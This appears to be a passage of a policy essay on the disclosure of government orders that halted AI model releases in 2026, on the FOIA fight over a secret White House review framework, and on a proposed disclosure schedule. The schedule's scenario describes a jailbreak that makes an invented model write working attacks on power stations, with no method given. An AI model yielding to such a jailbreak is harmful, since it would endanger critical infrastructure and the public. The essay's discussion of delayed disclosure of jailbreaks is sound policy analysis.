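A company can appeal a halt without telling the public about it. Customers, competitors and legislators have no part in the appeal, but they may want to know whether a government asked for the halt, what law it relied on, what evidence it had, and on what terms the halt ended. In June 2026 they learned almost all of this from the companies and the press.

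| | Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Request to limit GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| That a government asked | 12 June, from Anthropic | 25 June, from the press; OpenAI confirmed it the next day |
| Legal basis | 12 June in outline, from Anthropic; 16 June in more detail, from Bloomberg | None invoked; on 7 July a White House official called the process voluntary |
| Evidence | From 12 June, in Anthropic's account; Commerce published none | An unnamed source's remark on 25 June that the model had "Mythos-like" capability |
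| Terms of the ending | 26 June to 1 July, from letters that reporters saw and from Anthropic | Neither side published any |

Commerce doesn't publish is-informed letters, as Just Security notes. Secrecy makes sense when a letter warns a chip maker about one Chinese buyer, because publishing it would tip off the buyer, but it makes much less sense when a letter takes a product away from millions of people. A US official confirmed within a day that the department had sent the letter to Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). But the department didn't answer questions about its legal authority, Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters. Bloomberg saw a copy of the letter and reported its contents on 16 June.

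Outsiders also had no official test results to compare with Anthropic's account. Shortly before the order, the White House told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI continued testing but shared its results only with other parts of the government, according to Mahasenan's *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (2026).

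The GPT-5.6 request became public because people at or close to OpenAI talked. Altman told staff about it on Wednesday 24 June, and The Information reported it the next day. OpenAI would probably have had to explain its limited launch on Friday anyway. But if officials had asked it to delay the whole launch by three weeks, and nobody had talked, the public might never have heard of the request.

The record is least complete on the terms under which both halts ended. In the 26 June letter that partly eased the order, Lutnick mentioned Anthropic's promise to work on "protocols and standards and releases" without elaborating, Axios reported. When he lifted the order, he wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026).

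### The review framework that the White House won't publish

The White House has also refused to publish its voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. It planned to give details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) notes that smaller and open-source developers were mostly absent from the preview.

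Protect Democracy requested the text on 7 August, and later sued for it, under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which entitles the public to government records unless an exemption applies. The Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it needed more than 20 days because of limited resources. In mid-September the government released 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, called the release "very partly" revealing. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that on 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

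The government did have to list what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list:

- The framework itself is seven pages long and dated 31 July. The government claims that it is covered by exemptions for national security, cybersecurity information and internal deliberations.
- A draft executive order from May discusses the agencies' legal authority. The government withheld it as internal deliberation.
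- The other 28 records are messages to AI companies, dated 25 June to 17 September, that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a model. The government argues that they draw on confidential customer lists.

It is still unclear whether officials approved OpenAI's customers for GPT-5.6 or only commented on them, and the messages are relevant to that question. The earliest is dated the day before the limited release. If the government's description is accurate, officials were approving customers, which fits what Altman told his staff better than what OpenAI told the public.

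The government's reasons for withholding the framework have changed. In August a White House official told Axios that "just because things are unclassified" didn't mean the administration would "broadcast them to everyone". By October the government was relying on the exemption for classified information and warning of "grave damage to national security". Either the official was speaking imprecisely or someone classified the text later. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) points out that the June executive order classifies only the method for measuring hacking ability, not the rest of the framework.

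The other exemptions seem to vary in strength. The exemption for internal deliberations normally protects advice given before a decision, but the framework is the finished product, and the White House had already shown a draft to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The exemption for cybersecurity information mainly protects what companies tell the government about threats, so it applies less naturally to rules that the government wrote. The argument for withholding customer lists is much stronger. No court seems to have ruled on any of these claims.

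Critics on the left and right have objected, though most accept some secrecy. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told the *Daily Signal* that there might be good reasons to classify the test but "no good reason to hide how the program works". Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, called the decision disappointing. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, has 28 signatories, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the liberal Center for American Progress. The signatories argue that rules shared only with the largest developers could entrench those developers.

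Semafor published the milder view that the government may have little to hide because it hasn't yet worked out how to evaluate these models. The framework's length gives this view some support, since seven pages can't contain much detail. But if the view is right, publishing the framework would do the government little harm beyond embarrassment.

### What secrecy protects

Governments have three good reasons to keep some details of a halt secret. Publishing a working jailbreak is dangerous until the developer has fixed it, and for longer if it works on other companies' models. Evidence may come from a spy or an intercepted message, and revealing it could expose the source. News of a halt can also hurt a company commercially, especially if it reveals an unreleased product to competitors.

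The first two reasons apply mainly to the evidence. Officials can name the statute they used without giving anyone a jailbreak. Anthropic even described the technique in general terms on 12 June, but the description was of little use to an attacker because the company was withdrawing Fable 5 that evening. The commercial reason is good before a launch but weak afterwards, when customers can see that the product has gone.

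The main argument for openness is that people need the information to make decisions. Customers need to know whether to wait for a model or replace it, and competitors need to know what standard applies to them. At the July House hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks complained that officials increasingly make policy through private letters to individual companies, according to S&P Global.

Disclosure also lets outsiders detect or rule out favouritism. *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (Londoño, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that secrecy invites suspicion of cronyism whether officials approve a model or block it. An administration that acts fairly can therefore benefit from publishing its reasons. Londoño accepts that some details could help attackers, but wants officials to withhold only those rather than the whole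 process.

Partial disclosure meets most of both sides' concerns. In an August letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff, five senators asked the administration for an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary. The House members who wrote to Lutnick in June offered to hold a classified roundtable, according to the Office of Representative Liccardo. The same approach would work for a halt. The government could publish the fact of the halt, its legal basis and the general type of danger, and show the rest to the developer and a few legislators.

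Delaying publication works well for technical evidence, which loses most of its value to attackers once developers have fixed the flaw, but badly for the fact of a halt, because customers have to make plans at once. Delay also does little against favouritism with short-lived effects, such as giving one party's campaign early access before an election. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) makes a similar point about the framework, arguing that the value of the records "is measured in weeks". An independent body, such as a congressional committee, therefore has to see the full record while the halt is still in force.

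### What reports on demands for user data have achieved

Technology companies already publish reports on government requests for users' data. Google began doing so in 2010, and most large American internet companies followed, many of them after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US surveillance in 2013. The reports typically give the number of requests from each country, how many accounts they covered and how often the company handed over data.

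In the United States, companies can't publish exact counts of the secret national security demands they receive. The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 lets them report the counts in bands 100 to 1,000 wide. A company that chooses the narrowest band must combine all types of demand into one annual figure, and it reports "0–99" whether it received none or 99. In the more detailed formats, a company that gets its first foreign-intelligence order for a new service must wait 540 days before including it in its figures. Twitter sued in 2014 for the right to publish exact numbers, but a federal appeals court ruled against it in 2023, accepting that the numbers could help adversaries work out which services to avoid.

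The reports revealed a hidden practice and gave people figures that didn't come from the government. The 2015 law also requires intelligence officials to publish their own annual totals, and it made gag orders easier to challenge. The FBI can demand customer records without a judge's approval by sending a company a national security letter. If the company objects to the letter's gag order, the government has 30 days to ask a court to uphold the order. Yahoo, Google and others have since published some of these letters.

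But a count doesn't show whether any demand was justified. Companies also count in different ways, so their figures are hard to compare. The number of demands on the largest companies has grown greatly since the reports began. Part of the growth comes from these companies having more users, but publicity hasn't stopped it.

Bands would be useless for reporting requests to halt a model. They work when a company receives hundreds of demands, but only a few developers make frontier models, and each might get one or two such requests a year. A band of 0–99 would hide them all. The main reason for bands is to avoid alerting suspects who may not know that the FBI has asked for their emails. That reason doesn't apply here, because customers notice when a model disappears. Developers should publish exact numbers, including zero, and count requests they refused. The procedure for challenging gag orders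 carries over better, since it requires the government to go to court.

### What investors are entitled to know

American securities law requires listed companies to give investors some of this information, though often later than customers need it. Companies must report certain events, such as entering or ending a major contract, within four business days. A government halt isn't on the list, so it triggers a report only if it causes one of those events. Quarterly and annual reports must cover important risks and legal proceedings, so a costly halt should become public within months.

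A company also can't mislead investors in what it does publish. Suppose Harrow, the invented company from the earlier examples, is listed in New York and warns in a report that a government "could" restrict its models. If the science ministry has already asked it to withdraw H-4, that warning is misleading, and shareholders could sue. Saying nothing at all is safer for Harrow, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that investors can sue over an omission under the main antifraud rule only if it makes another statement misleading.

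All of this applies only to information that is "material", meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For something that may not happen, courts consider both how likely it is and how large its effect would be. If H-4 earns half of Harrow's revenue and there is a 20% chance that the ministry's request will end in a long withdrawal, the expected loss is about 10% of revenue while the withdrawal lasts, which is probably material. The same request to Google might not be material, because one model contributes a much smaller share of its parent company's income. Investors in the largest companies could therefore learn less about halts than investors in specialised developers.

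Anthropic wasn't yet listed in June, but Bloomberg reported that it had confidentially filed to go public a few weeks before the order. Companies face stricter liability for what they leave out of the documents used to sell new shares, so the order would have been hard to omit. In the EU, by contrast, listed companies must publish price-sensitive information as soon as possible and need a legitimate reason to delay.

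A 2023 US Securities and Exchange Commission rule shows how to require prompt disclosure while keeping some information secret. A listed company that suffers a serious cyberattack must disclose it within four business days of deciding that it is material, but needn't reveal technical details that would hamper its response. The attorney general can delay the disclosure by 30 days if it would endanger national security or public safety. Each extension is limited and requires a new decision, so a named official is responsible for every period of delay.

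### A schedule for one halt

Suppose the ministry orders Harrow on Monday 1 March to withdraw H-4, which is on general sale. An intelligence agency has found a jailbreak that makes the model write working attacks on power stations. Harrow blocks the jailbreak, and the ministry lifts the order on 22 March. The two could divide the duties like this:

| Deadline | Harrow | The ministry |
|---|---|---|
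| 2 March | Tells customers that a government order is the cause, which services are affected and what they can use instead | Confirms the order, names the law and the responsible official, and describes the danger as "cyberattacks"; gives Harrow the evidence and a legislative committee the full file |
| 5 March | Informs investors, if the halt is material | Nothing further |
| 8 March | Publishes its response, including any disagreement | Publishes its reasons without the jailbreak, the conditions for lifting the order, and whether it has tested rival models |
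| 24 March | Publishes every promise it made to end the halt | Publishes the same terms and the test result that justified lifting the order |
| 20 June | Publishes a technical account of the jailbreak and the fix | Publishes its evidence, except what would expose a source |
| The following January | Reports how many requests and orders it received, and how it responded | Reports how many it made to all companies |

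The deadline of 20 June is 90 days after the halt ended. If the jailbreak still worked on other models, the ministry could extend the deadline once, with the committee's approval. If the ministry wanted Harrow to keep the order itself secret, it would have to persuade a judge within 30 days, as with a national security letter. Even if the judge agreed, Harrow would have to tell its customers that H-4 was unavailable.

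Publishing the terms on 24 March would discourage officials from demanding changes unrelated to the danger. The five senators asked how the administration records changes that officials request informally. Requiring both sides to publish the same list would expose any side deal that only one of them left out. The committee would need the power to question both sides to uncover a deal they had agreed to hide.

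Harrow should have longer to disclose a request made before launch, because no customer loses a product and the company may not want competitors to know that H-4 exists. It could disclose the request when it releases the model or after 60 days, whichever comes first. The ministry would still have to tell the committee about the request within a day.

Publicity could make officials reluctant to contact companies informally, so that problems a private call could have solved would end in formal orders. This would mostly affect requests that officials wouldn't be willing to defend publicly. Companies might also exaggerate the government's concerns, because calling a model too dangerous to allow makes it sound powerful. Requiring the ministry that made the request to publish its own account would make such exaggeration easier to spot.

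Harrow can't force the ministry to keep to this schedule, and a ministry would probably need a law to bind its successors. But a developer can adopt its own column of the schedule immediately. Anthropic's statement of 12 June would have met the first deadline.
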